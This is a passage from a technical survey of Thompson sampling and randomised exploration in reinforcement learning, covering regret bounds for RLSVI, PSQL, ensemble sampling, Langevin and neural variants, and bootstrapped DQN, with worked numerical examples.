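In general, the bound contains the factor (n + p)^(n+p), which is about 17 million for six state variables and two controls. The factor becomes polynomial if the matrix that maps each state to the next under the best controller is invertible.

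Thompson sampling has no advantage in the regret rate. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that the best possible regret is of order p√(nT), up to logarithms, and that a form of epsilon-greedy exploration achieves it, although random exploration was hopeless in the chain of states from the first section. The method's main drawback is that it needs a stabilising controller from the start, as Kargin and colleagues point out. Their own algorithm does not need one, and it also avoids searching for the most favourable system, a problem that is NP-hard in general.

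Some structured problems allow much lower regret. When the controller is u = −kx, the learner observes only the combined effect a − bk. If a rises by ks and b by s, this quantity stays the same, but the best k changes if the objective penalizes control. To detect the change, the learner has to depart from the best controller, which increases regret. If b is known, any change in a also changes a − bk, so the learner can detect it without departing from that controller.

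*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) turned this into an exact criterion for systems within a distance of order T^(−1/4) of a known one. If some invisible change alters the best controller, the worst-case regret is of order √T. Otherwise it is of order log T, or bounded if the best controller does not change to first order in any direction. Liu's algorithm achieves the logarithmic rate by acting on its best estimate, without sampling.

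### Environments with no fixed form

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) drops the assumption that the environment is an MDP. What happens next may depend on the whole history, and the learner may see only part of the state. It has a countable list of possible environments, such as all computable ones, and gives each a positive prior probability.

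The learner draws one environment from the posterior and follows the best policy for it over one effective horizon, the number of steps that contains almost all the weight of future rewards. If each reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the first 459 steps contain 99% of the weight. The learner then draws another environment, and the share of the weight beyond the horizon shrinks towards zero over time.

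Leike and colleagues prove that this learner is asymptotically optimal in mean. In every environment on the list, the expected difference between the best value achievable from the current history onwards and the value of the learner's policy approaches zero over time.

The reason is that the learner keeps drawing any environment that retains some posterior probability. If that environment's predictions about its own best policy were wrong, the learner would discover this by following the policy. So the drawn environment and the true one eventually nearly agree on the value of each environment's best policy. The true environment's best policy cannot beat the drawn environment's best policy in the drawn environment, so it cannot beat it by much in the true one. The argument requires the true environment to have positive prior probability, which excludes continuous priors.

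Convergence in mean still allows the learner to make mistakes forever, as long as they become rare. In one of the paper's examples, a blocked path might open at some unknown time. The learner keeps checking it and loses a fixed amount of value each time, even if the path never opens.

A more serious weakness is that the definition compares values only from the current history onwards. In "heaven and hell", a learner that ends up in hell counts as optimal from then on, because every action there is equally bad. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal learner must explore every trap, because any of them might contain treasure.

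The regret bound relies on the assumption that the environment is recoverable. Recoverability is defined by comparing a learner that acts optimally from the start with one that behaves as badly as possible until time t and then switches to the best policy. In a recoverable environment, the difference between the values they can expect from time t onwards approaches zero as t grows. The one-way door environment is not recoverable, because no later policy can undo the choice.

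Whether an environment is recoverable also depends on how the learner discounts future rewards. With a constant discount factor of 0.99, being ten steps away from the only reward reduces the value by about 10%, however late it happens, so even weakly communicating environments can be unrecoverable. If the effective horizon grows with time, the loss from the same ten steps keeps shrinking, and every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable.

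If the environments are recoverable and the horizon grows more slowly than t, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in every environment on the list. The theorem gives no rate, and Leike and colleagues think one is unlikely to exist for such broad classes.

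## Sampling value functions instead of models

The versions of posterior sampling for MDPs described so far draw a complete model and then plan in it, which is practical only for small problems. A warehouse that stocks six products at ten possible levels each and chooses among ten orders every day has a million states. Its table of transition probabilities has 10^13 entries, and planning 20 days ahead takes about 2 × 10^14 operations. With a separate Dirichlet prior for each state-action pair, the learner would also learn nothing about states it has not visited. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes PSRL as limited to problems with finitely many states and actions, where learning the model and planning may be tractable.

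However, the learner needs only the values Qₕ(s, a) to choose an action. If 100 features describe each state and action, and the value at each step is a weighted sum of them, a 20-day horizon requires only 2,000 weights. In *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014) proposed randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), which draws these weights at random and acts greedily on the resulting values.

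### Adding noise and fitting backwards

A learner could in principle keep a posterior over value functions and draw from it. But Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, expect exact Bayesian inference of this kind to be intractable. RLSVI replaces it with ordinary regression on noisy data. Before each episode, the learner:

1. adds independent normal noise with variance β to every reward it has recorded, and draws a random prior guess for the weights
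2. fits the weights for the last step to the noisy rewards by least squares, with a penalty for moving away from the prior guess
3. works back one step at a time, fitting each step's weights to the targets r + w + maxₐ′ Q̃ₕ₊₁(s′, a′), where w is the noise and Q̃ₕ₊₁ is the function it has just fitted for the next step
4. takes the action with the highest fitted value in every state it meets during the episode.

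The noise has a Bayesian justification in simple regression. Suppose an unknown number has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance β, and the learner has n measurements of it with normal noise of variance β. The posterior is normal, its mean is the sum of the measurements divided by n + 1, and its variance is β/(n + 1). The learner can draw from it by adding fresh noise of variance β to each measurement, drawing one value from the prior, and averaging all n + 1 numbers. Adding noise to the data in this way also gives posterior samples in linear regression with many weights.

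When the learner keeps a separate value for every state and action, RLSVI amounts to adding noise to the average rewards in the observed MDP and then planning in the modified MDP. The transition probabilities stay at their observed frequencies. RLSVI's practical advantage over PSRL appears when values are represented with features, because the learner can then fit the values without building a model.

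### How noise at a later state changes an earlier choice

Suppose a doctor can treat a patient immediately or refer the patient to a clinic, which offers a standard treatment and a new one. A recovery is worth 1, and the referral itself earns nothing. With β = 1, the drawn values have the following distributions, based on the records.

| Step | Action | Patients so far | Recovered | Mean of draw | Standard deviation |
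|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treat at once | 9,999 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 | Refer | 9,999 | Depends on step 2 | Drawn value of the clinic | 0.01 |
| 2 | Standard treatment | 9,996 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| 2 | New treatment | 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The learner starts with the clinic. The three outcomes for the new treatment are 0, 0 and 1. Suppose the noise terms are 0.9, −0.3 and 0.6, and the prior guess is 0.8. The drawn value is the average of 0.9, −0.3, 1.6 and 0.8, which is 0.75. This exceeds the value of the standard treatment, so the clinic is worth 0.75 in this draw. At the first step, the learner therefore values the referral at about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for treating at once. It refers the patient and then uses the new treatment.

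The learner makes this choice whenever the draw for the new treatment exceeds 0.5, which happens 31% of the time. A greedy learner would never refer anyone. Adding noise only at the first step would not help either, because the learner has so much data on referrals that, if it valued the clinic at 0.4, it would refer a patient less than once in a trillion decisions. RLSVI explores here because the uncertainty about the new treatment raises the value of the referral that leads to it.

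The effect weakens if the uncertain action is harder to reach. If half of all referrals went to a clinic with only the standard treatment, the draw for the new treatment would have to exceed 0.6, and the probability of a referral would fall to 24%.

### Where the draw differs from a posterior draw

In this example, RLSVI happens to match Thompson sampling almost exactly. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the new treatment is Beta(2, 3), which gives a 5/16, or 31%, chance that its success rate is above one half. But if 99 patients have received the new treatment and 25 have recovered, RLSVI still refers a patient about once in 160 decisions, while the exact posterior probability that the success rate is above one half is less than one in a million.

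The difference arises because β = 1 is too large for a success-or-failure outcome. At a success rate of 25%, the variance of one outcome is only 0.19. Setting β to 0.19 makes needless referrals very rare after 99 patients, but it also cuts the probability of a referral after three patients from 31% to about 12%. A fixed amount of normal noise cannot match the posterior at both sample sizes. Osband and colleagues' 2017 paper also describes a version that resamples the recorded data with replacement. Bootstrapped deep Q-networks are based on the same idea. This version needs no noise variance, and its randomness can differ from state to state. However, an action with a single recorded outcome gets the same outcome in every resample, so the learner still needs a random prior guess.

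A more basic difference appears when there are several steps. Russo (2019) points out in *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* that Bayes' rule needs a likelihood, which a value function does not have. An MDP specifies transition probabilities, but many MDPs with different transition probabilities have the same value function. The regression targets also contain the learner's own drawn values for the next step, so they are not independent measurements. Even with normal noise, the maximum over actions makes the final values non-normal. RLSVI therefore does not guarantee probability matching, which the Bayesian proofs for PSRL depend on.

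Osband, Van Roy and Wen use a weaker property called stochastic optimism. One random quantity is stochastically optimistic for another if its average is at least as high after applying any increasing convex function to both. They show that, with enough noise, RLSVI's drawn values have this property relative to the true values under an independent Dirichlet prior. The draws are then at least as high as the true values on average, and the Bayesian regret is of order H²√(SAK), which is √H times the minimax rate. Russo objects that hard problems may be extremely unlikely under such a prior.

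### How much noise a worst-case guarantee needs

On a fixed MDP, the draws must be optimistic about the best policy often enough to correct an estimate that is too low. Independent noise is inefficient at this because it partly cancels. Suppose the learner underestimates the value of the best policy by 0.1 at each of 100 places, for a total error of 10. If it adds independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 at each place, the total noise has a standard deviation of only 1. To match the total error, the noise at each place has to be √100 = 10 times as large.

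In an MDP, the best policy may depend on HS combinations of step and state, so Russo makes the standard deviation of the noise larger than the estimation error by a factor of √(HS). After n visits the estimation error is about H/√n, so β has to be of order SH³, ignoring logarithms. Thompson sampling for linear bandits inflates the posterior in the same way, with d in place of HS. Unless the estimates are badly wrong, which is rare, each episode's draw then has at least a 16% chance of being optimistic about the best policy.

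Russo's worst-case regret bound, of order H³S^(3/2)√(AK), is large partly because the noise accumulates over the episode. The proof allows drawn values of order H^(5/2)√S, which is 8,000 for a problem with 20 states and 20 steps, although no policy's true value can exceed 20. Russo conjectured that a more careful analysis could remove a factor of S.

*Improved Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* (Agrawal, Chen and Jiang, 2020) reduced the bound by a factor of √(HS) by limiting these extreme values. Its algorithm gives each action the highest possible value until the learner has tried it often enough for the noise to be small. This early phase is extremely long. With 20 states, 5 actions, 20 steps, 10,000 episodes and a 1% tolerance for failure, the paper's formula requires about 280 million visits to each combination of step, state and action, so a learner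 that followed it would value all actions equally for the entire run.

The remaining excess disappears if the noise terms do not cancel. In 2017, Osband and colleagues recommended reusing the same noise when a state-action pair appears at several planning steps, since fresh noise would average out. Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Optimal Randomized Exploration for Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, go further and use a single random seed for the whole episode. In the example with 100 places, noise that always has the same sign reaches a total standard deviation of 10 without any widening. Xiong, Shen and colleagues also scale the noise to the variance of the future values instead of the worst case, and clip the values so that both optimistic and pessimistic draws stay reasonably frequent. Their algorithm's worst-case regret is of order √(SAH³K), the minimax rate up to logarithmic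 factors.

This worst-case guarantee is stronger than any that has been proved for unmodified PSRL, but the algorithm that achieves it approximates the posterior less closely. A shared seed raises or lowers the values of all uncertain actions together, while independent posterior draws let high and low values offset each other. Osband and Van Roy attributed PSRL's advantage over UCRL2 to this offsetting, so the shared-seed version may explore more than necessary on ordinary problems.

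### Linear MDPs

The bounds above contain S, so they do not cover the large problems for which RLSVI was designed. Zanette, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2019), in *Frequentist Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration*, proved the first worst-case bound for a version that generalises across states. They assume a linear MDP, in which the d known features φ(s, a) determine both the average reward and the transition probabilities:

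r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ and P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · ψ(s′),

where the vectors θ and ψ(s′) are unknown and may change from step to step. If a policy has value function V at the next step, its value at the current step is

Q(s, a) = φ(s, a) · [θ + Σ ψ(s′)V(s′)].

The expression in brackets does not depend on s or a, so every policy's values are a weighted sum of the features. Without such a condition, the features may fail to represent the targets at some step. The resulting errors feed into the targets for earlier steps, and regret can grow in proportion to T.

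The learner adds normal noise to the fitted weights, with more noise in directions where it has less data. Estimation errors can add up over H steps, so the noise must be √H times as large as the error bound for one step. A draw is then optimistic with probability at least about 16%. Zanette and colleagues avoid ordinary clipping because cutting off high values would make optimistic draws less likely. When an action's features point in a poorly explored direction, they instead use the highest possible value, then move gradually to the fitted value as data accumulate.

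With T = HK steps in total, their regret bound is of order

H²d²√T + H⁵d⁴.

The first term exceeds the bound for a comparable optimistic algorithm by a factor of √(Hd), or about 14 with ten features and 20 steps. For a problem of that size, the whole bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 40 billion steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound also gains a term of order εdH(1 + εdH²)T if the true rewards and transition probabilities differ from the linear model by up to ε. In the same problem, an ε of 0.001 makes this term equal to T, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

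Zanette and colleagues left open whether the extra factor of √(Hd) is unavoidable for randomised exploration. There is some reason to hope it can be avoided, since Abeille and colleagues later removed the extra √d for linear bandits when the action set is suitably rounded.

### Q-learning with posterior sampling

RLSVI refits its estimates to all past data before every episode. In Zanette and colleagues' version with finitely many actions, total computing time grows with the square of the number of episodes. Q-learning takes less computation because it updates one stored value after each step and then discards the observation. *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025) combines Q-learning with random draws in an algorithm called PSQL.

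For each step, state and action, PSQL keeps a mean Q̂ and a count n of past visits. It treats the value as normally distributed around Q̂ with variance 64H³/(n + 1). The mean starts at H, the highest possible total reward. At each step, the learner draws a value for every action available in the current state and takes the action with the highest draw. It then forms a target z from the reward and an estimate of the next state's value, and updates

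Q̂ ← (1 − α)Q̂ + αz, with α = (H + 1)/(H + n),

where n now includes the latest visit. For unbiased measurements with normal noise, Bayes' rule would give α = 1/n. Early targets are biased, however, because they rely on poor estimates of later values. PSQL therefore gives recent targets more weight. With H = 20, the hundredth target gets a weight of 17.5% instead of 1%. The paper derives this rule from a modified form of Bayesian inference that adds extra uncertainty when n is small.

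PSQL draws new samples at every step. Resampling this often would prevent PSRL from following a consistent plan, but in PSQL the stored means provide the consistency. To form a target, the learner finds the action with the highest mean in the next state, draws many values from that action's distribution and uses the largest. Uncertainty about a later state therefore raises the means of the actions that lead there, and the increase persists from one step to the next.

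The proof needs this target. With a single draw, each target would be optimistic with some constant probability, but an optimistic estimate at the first step would need optimistic targets at all later steps. If that probability were 0.14, the chance of 20 optimistic targets in a row would be about 1 in 10^17. In a problem with 20 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and 10,000 episodes, taking the largest of about 140 draws makes each target optimistic almost every time. If the learner took the largest draw over all actions, the target could depend on an action it rarely takes, whose uncertainty would then shrink too slowly. Using the action with the highest mean avoids this, because if that action were much more uncertain than the others, its draw would often be the highest and the learner would soon try it.

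With high probability, PSQL's regret on any fixed MDP is of order √(SAH⁵K). The table compares this with the bounds for RLSVI, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column gives the excess for 20 states and 20 steps.

| Algorithm | Worst-case regret | Excess over the minimax rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLSVI (Russo) | H³S^(3/2)√(AK) | SH^(3/2) | 1,789 |
| RLSVI with clipping (Agrawal, Chen and Jiang) | S√(AH⁵K) | H√S | 89 |
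| PSQL | √(SAH⁵K) | H | 20 |
| RLSVI with a single seed (Xiong and colleagues) | √(SAH³K) | None | 1 |

The PSQL paper's comparison table omits Xiong and colleagues' result, which makes RLSVI look weaker than it is. PSQL's advantage over their version of RLSVI is its simpler updates. The paper sketches a more complex variant of PSQL that would improve its bound by a factor of √H.

The experiments used chains of 7 to 14 states and 4 × 4 grids with holes, where moves often went in the wrong direction. Over ten random instances of each, a simpler version of PSQL that used a single draw per action in its targets had the lowest regret, beating RLSVI, another randomised form of Q-learning and an optimistic form of Q-learning. The version with the proof still did much better than the optimistic algorithm.

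Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati tuned the constants of most of the algorithms to these problems, so the results do not test the amount of noise that the theorem requires. The standard deviation they used for PSQL was about 1/320 of the one in the theorem, when both are measured relative to the highest possible value. They leave the regret of the simpler version as an open problem.

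## Which guarantees survive an approximate posterior

Most of the theorems so far assume that the learner draws from its exact posterior. The learner can update a Beta or Dirichlet posterior by counting, and a normal one with linear algebra. Nobody knows how to compute the exact posterior for a neural network, so the learner has to draw from an approximation Q instead of the true posterior P. The effect on regret depends less on the size of the error in Q than on its direction and on whether it shrinks as data accumulate.

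### Small errors that never shrink

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, measure the error by the alpha-divergence,

D_α(P, Q) = (1 − ∫ p^α · q^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α)),

where p and q are the densities of P and Q. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and α determines which mistakes count most. As α approaches 1, it becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, the average of log(p/q) under P. This is large when Q rarely produces hypotheses that are plausible under P. As α approaches 0, it becomes the average of log(q/p) under Q, which is large when Q often produces hypotheses that are almost impossible under P. Variational inference, a common method that fits a simple distribution to the posterior, usually minimises the version with α = 0.

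For every α and every tolerance ε above zero, Phan and colleagues construct a bandit problem and an approximation whose error stays below ε in every round but whose regret grows in proportion to T. A medical example shows both ways this can happen. A doctor knows that a standard treatment cures 50% of patients. A new treatment cures either 60% or 40%, with equal prior probability. Its true cure rate is 60%.

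Suppose the doctor has treated many patients and the posterior puts almost all its probability on the new treatment being better. The approximation moves 1% of the probability to the new treatment being worse. With α = 1, the error is −log 0.99, or about 0.01. The doctor gives 1% of patients the standard treatment forever, which loses 10 cures over 10,000 patients and 1,000 over a million. More data cannot help, because the posterior is already right. A similar construction works for every α above 0.

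Suppose the approximation always draws the hypothesis that the new treatment is worse. The doctor never tries it, so the posterior stays at one half and the error with α = 0 stays at log 2, or 0.69. The loss is 1,000 cures over 10,000 patients. If the prior gave a 99% chance that the new treatment was worse, the error would be only 0.01. This construction works for every α below 1. The cure rate of the standard treatment can also be unknown, as long as knowing it would give no information about the difference between the two treatments.

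### When random exploration restores learning

With α = 0, a bounded error rules out the first kind of failure. Suppose Q keeps drawing a false hypothesis 1% of the time while that hypothesis's posterior probability falls from one in a million to 10^−100. The error then rises from 0.08 to 2.2, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Q therefore has to narrow once the posterior does. The remaining danger is that the learner never collects the data needed to narrow the posterior.

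Phan and colleagues prove that random exploration removes this danger when α is 0 or negative. In round t, the learner picks an arm uniformly at random with probability pₜ and otherwise follows Q. If pₜ approaches zero but the sum of the pₜ is infinite, the learner pulls every arm infinitely often and its regret is sublinear, however large the fixed tolerance ε. Random exploration does not remove the danger when α is positive.

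The theorem gives no rate, and the choice of pₜ matters greatly. With a tolerance of 3, sampling from Q can keep avoiding the new treatment until the posterior probability that it is worse falls below e^−3, or about 5%. This takes about 36 patients on the new treatment. If pₜ = 1/t, random choices alone need about 10^31 patients in total to reach that number. If pₜ = 1/√t, they need about 1,300, and over 10,000 patients they result in only about 10 fewer cures. The theorem assumes a continuous prior, so this two-valued example is only a guide to the scale.

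In simulations with 50 arms and 3,000 rounds, random exploration lowered the regret of variational inference and of a small ensemble. When Phan and colleagues tested both methods on posteriors built from data that exact Thompson sampling had collected, regret fell sharply, which suggests that the main problem was poor data. In a problem with two arms, random exploration did not help an approximation whose draws were 4.5 times too wide.

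### How fast the error has to shrink

Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, give a more precise answer for linear bandits with a normal prior. Let pₜ(a) now be the posterior probability that action a is best, and qₜ(a) the probability that the learner takes it. Probability matching makes the two equal. For any other learner, the Hellinger distance hₜ measures the mismatch:

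hₜ² = Σ (√pₜ(a) − √qₜ(a))².

Their bound is

Bayesian regret ≤ c₁√(d · H(a⋆) · T) + c₂ Σ √E[hₜ²],

where c₁ and c₂ depend mainly on the scale of the rewards and the noise. The first term is the information-ratio bound for exact Thompson sampling, and the second is the price of the mismatch. If hₜ shrinks like 1/√t, the second term grows like √T and the usual rate survives. If hₜ stays constant, the second term grows in proportion to T.

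This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Linear Thompson sampling with widened draws has a worst-case guarantee even though its draws are far from the posterior. With 100 features and tenfold widening, the divergence with α = 1 is about 181 in every round. But the widened draws still narrow as data accumulate, so bad actions become rare. In Phan and colleagues' first construction, by contrast, the probability of a bad action stops falling.

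### Ensemble sampling

The most studied approximation is ensemble sampling, which Lu and Van Roy (2017) proposed in *Ensemble Sampling* for models such as neural networks. In a linear bandit, the learner starts by drawing m sets of weights from the prior. In each round, it:

1. picks one of the m models at random and takes the action that is best under it
2. observes the reward and gives each model its own copy, with independent normal noise added
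3. refits each model by least squares to its noisy rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting weights.

RLSVI also adds noise to rewards, but it redraws the noise for the whole history before every episode. An ensemble keeps the old noise, so its updates take much less computation. Over 10,000 rounds, redrawing all the noise every round takes about 50 million random numbers, while an ensemble of 30 models takes about 300,000.

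If the learner fixed its actions in advance, each model would be an independent draw from the exact posterior. In practice, the learner uses the models to choose its actions, so the models affect their own training data. The learner also has only m draws to choose from, while Thompson sampling makes a new draw every round.

Suppose the learner knows that arm A pays 0.5, and arm B has a 10% chance of being better. If the learner uses ten models sampled from the posterior, there is a 35% chance that none of them ranks B first. The learner then never pulls B, so no model's estimate of B changes. If B is in fact better, the learner keeps losing reward forever. Exact Thompson sampling would soon draw a high value for B and try it. With 88 models, the chance that none ranks B first is below 1 in 10,000. To keep this chance below 1/T, the number of models has to grow like log T.

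Lu and Van Roy announced a theorem that about log T models were enough to keep the extra loss per round below any fixed level. They first argued that, after any history, the share of models favouring each action is probably close to the posterior probability that that action is best. This let them pair the ensemble's next action with the one Thompson sampling would take after the same history. They then added up the losses of the paired Thompson sampling actions and treated the total as the regret of Thompson sampling.

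Qin and colleagues point out that the last step is wrong, because Thompson sampling would have collected different data. In the example above, if no model favours B, the paired Thompson sampler gets no results from B, so it chooses B with 10% probability in every round. A real Thompson sampler would have learned from its first few pulls of B. Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári (2023) report in *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* that Lu and Van Roy have confirmed the error. According to Qin and colleagues, Phan and colleagues' analysis of ensembles inherits it.

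### How many models are enough

Qin and colleagues gave the first correct regret bound for ensemble sampling, but it matches the bound for exact Thompson sampling only when the ensemble has about NT/d models, where N is the number of arms, T the number of rounds and d the number of features. With 1,000 arms, 10,000 rounds and ten features, that is a million models, 100 times the number of rounds.

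Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári reduced the number of models needed to the order of d log T, for a version of ensemble sampling that randomly flips the sign of the chosen model's noise. Their worst-case regret bound is of order d^(5/2) · √T, ignoring logarithms. The bound gets worse as the ensemble grows, which they think suggests that a better analysis may be possible. In 2026, Janz and colleagues removed the extra factor of d without flipping signs, matching the d^(3/2) · √T benchmark for widened Thompson sampling.

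Both proofs need enough of the models to be optimistic at all times. In the 2026 version, for any given direction and in every round, at least a tenth of the models must have noise that leans far enough in that direction. This is difficult to show because earlier noise influences later actions, so Janz and colleagues use Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose change over a time τ is normally distributed with variance τ.

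When the learner takes action x, the accumulated noise of model j in a fixed direction u changes by (u · x) times a fresh standard normal draw. The change in a Brownian motion run for time (u · x)² has the same distribution. Each model therefore follows its own independent Brownian motion, and the learner's actions affect only the speed of a clock that all the models share. A bound that holds at all times on this clock holds whatever actions the learner takes.

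The theorem requires

m ≥ 2000 · d · log(T/δ),

and its regret bound holds with probability at least 1 − 4δ. With d = 10, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this is about 276,000 models for a guarantee that holds 96% of the time.

Such constants come from the proof and do not measure how many models a learner needs in practice. In this example, the same argument requires about 470 models for a single direction and about 4,800 to cover every direction in ten dimensions. The rest of the bound comes from replacing a complicated condition with a simple formula. Qin and colleagues note that ensembles of 30 models or fewer often do well in experiments.

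The ensemble also can't be too small. Janz and colleagues prove that ensemble sampling can have regret proportional to T if the number of models, m, is at most half the number of features, d. Suppose there are five models and ten features, the actions fill a ball of radius 1, and the true weights have length 1. The models' starting weights span at most five dimensions. The best action under a model points in the direction of its weights, so every action the learner takes lies in that span. The data then contain no information about the other directions, and the models never leave the span. For some true weights, there is at least a 50% chance that the span captures no more than half of their squared length. In that case, the learner earns at most √(1/2), or about 0.71, per round, while the best action earns 1. Over 10,000 rounds, it loses at least 2,900.

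Hwang and Oh (2026), in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, narrow the gap by reducing the ensemble size proved sufficient to the order of d log d + d log log T, with the same regret rate. Their algorithm redraws the noise in all the models whenever the amount of data in some direction has doubled since the last redraw, which happens at most 37 times in the example with ten features. The proof then has to control each set of noise only over a period in which the data change by a limited amount. Without constants, the new size is 45 models in the example, compared with 92 for d log T, but the paper doesn't specify its constant, so the result doesn't give a usable number.

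| Result | Order of ensemble size | Regret, without logarithms | Models in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | NT/d | √(dT), Bayesian | 1,000,000 with 1,000 arms |
| Janz and colleagues (2023) | d log T | d^(5/2) · √T | About 40,000 |
| Janz and colleagues (2026) | d log T | d^(3/2) · √T | About 276,000 |
| Hwang and Oh | d log d + d log log T | d^(3/2) · √T | Constant not given |

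In a linear bandit, the learner can draw from a normal posterior directly, so ensembles have no clear advantage there. Hwang and Oh's redraws also rely on the linear structure, because they use the matrix V that records the data in each direction. The linear results mainly test whether the method is sound, since it would be worrying if ensembles failed even in this setting.

### Langevin sampling

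Langevin sampling starts from some hypothesis θ and repeatedly moves it uphill on the log posterior while adding noise:

θ ← θ + (h/n) · (slope of the log posterior at θ) + √(2h/n) · z,

where n is the number of results, h is the step size and z is a standard normal number. Without the noise, θ would settle at the most probable hypothesis. With it, θ keeps moving and, after many small steps, is distributed approximately like a draw from the posterior.

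The error is easy to calculate when the learner estimates one average from n measurements with noise variance 1 and a flat prior. With h = 0.1, 44 steps remove 99% of the influence of the starting point. The variance of the draws stays about 5% too large, however many measurements there are. This does little harm because the standard deviation of the draws still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

In 2020, Eric Mazumdar and colleagues proved regret bounds for Thompson sampling with Langevin draws in bandits with separate parameters for each arm. They assumed that the distributions were smooth and log-concave, which rules out multiple peaks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* that this method starts each run from the previous draw. Because one more result changes the posterior only slightly, the number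 of steps per round can stay constant. However, the step size must change as data accumulate, and the learner must store all past rewards.

Wang and colleagues replace the repeated runs with a single noisy step per reward. The learner averages each result into its current estimate, with a weight that shrinks like 1/n, and can then discard the reward. Under similar assumptions, they prove a worst-case bound of order √(NT), up to logarithmic factors. The learner chooses an arm by drawing from a normal distribution around each estimate, so the method is closer to adding noise to an estimate than to sampling from the full posterior.

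Neither guarantee extends to ordinary neural networks, whose posteriors usually have many separate peaks. A learner that moves in small steps can stay near one peak for a very long time.

### When the prior is wrong

Even an exact posterior is misleading if the prior is wrong. Suppose the probability of any set of problems under the learner's prior differs from its true probability by at most ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, the regret on each problem over T rounds lies between 0 and T, so the error in the prior can raise the average regret by at most εT. For ten unrelated arms, an ε of 1% raises the earlier bound from 339 to 439 over 10,000 rounds, and from about 3,400 to 13,400 over a million rounds, where most of the total comes from the error in the prior. Unlike the earlier bound based on probability ratios, this one applies even when the prior rules out a problem that can occur.

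On a single problem, the loss often stops growing once the learner has tried the right arm a few times. Suppose the learner knows what arm A pays, and its normal prior for a better arm B is centred b standard deviations below A's payoff. The average wait before it first tries B is 44 rounds for b = 2, about 740 for b = 3 and about 31,600 for b = 4. During the wait, regret grows in proportion to T. The wait grows roughly like exp(b²/2), so a modest increase in the prior's error can make it much longer. Doubling the prior's standard deviation reduces b from 4 to 2 and the wait from about 31,600 rounds to 44.

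Phan and colleagues cite a regret bound from *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* for problems with two possible models and smooth likelihoods. The bound is of order √(T/p), where T is the number of rounds and p is the prior probability of the true model. If p is above zero, the average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows.

New data can correct a wrong prior, but not an approximation error that recurs in every round. In Phan and colleagues' second construction, the approximation ignores the better arm and has an error of log(1/z), where z is the prior probability of the wrong answer. So the more the prior favours the wrong arm, the smaller the approximation error that can prevent the learner from ever correcting that prior.

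### Neural Thompson sampling

Weitong Zhang and colleagues introduced neural Thompson sampling in 2021. A neural network predicts the reward of each action, and the learner uses the gradient of that prediction with respect to the network's weights as the action's feature vector. It computes the uncertainty of each prediction from these features, as in a linear bandit. It then draws a reward for each action from a normal distribution centered on the network's prediction and takes the action with the highest draw.

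The regret proof holds only where a very wide network behaves like a linear model. In a network with one hidden layer of w units and the usual scaling, the prediction is a sum over the units divided by √w. If all the units contribute equally, each weight has to move by only about 1/√w to change the prediction by 1, which is about 0.01 with 10,000 units. The gradients then hardly change during training, so the prediction is almost a weighted sum of fixed features. These features define the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are to the network.

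*Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Sun, Wang and Xu, 2025) extends ensemble sampling to this setting for a fixed, finite set of arms. Its worst-case regret bound is of order D^(3/2) · √T, up to logarithms, where D is the effective dimension of the kernel, roughly the number of feature directions that matter for the given arms and amount of data. D can be much smaller than the number of weights, but it may grow with T, and the bound is sublinear only if D grows more slowly than T^(1/3). At 10,000 rounds, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss once D is above about 21, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

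For generalised linear bandits, which do not need a wide network, Sun and colleagues prove a regret bound of order d^(3/2) · √T + d⁴, where d is the number of features and T is the number of rounds. With ten features, the d⁴ term alone is 10,000.

The proofs rely on the linear approximation, which fixes the network's features at their random starting values. These theorems therefore do not cover networks of ordinary width, whose features change during training.

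## Thompson sampling with deep networks in practice

The case for Thompson sampling with ordinary deep networks rests on experiments, not on regret bounds. Most of them build on the deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind used in 2015 to play Atari games from the screen image. A DQN takes a state as input and gives an estimated value for each action. When action a in state s earns reward r and leads to s′, training moves the estimate for (s, a) towards

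r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

where γ is the discount factor and an older copy of the network supplies the values on the right. An ordinary DQN explores by taking random actions. Thompson sampling instead needs a random draw of the whole value function, and the methods below differ mainly in how they make that draw.

### Ten heads on one network

Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, split the final layers of a DQN into ten heads. The heads share the layers that process the image, but each estimates the value of every action separately. At the start of each episode, the learner picks one head at random and takes the action with the highest value under that head until the episode ends. A random mask can determine which heads train on which data. This imitates the bootstrap, a statistical method that resamples the data to measure how much an estimate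 would vary. Ten heads added less than 20% to the running time.

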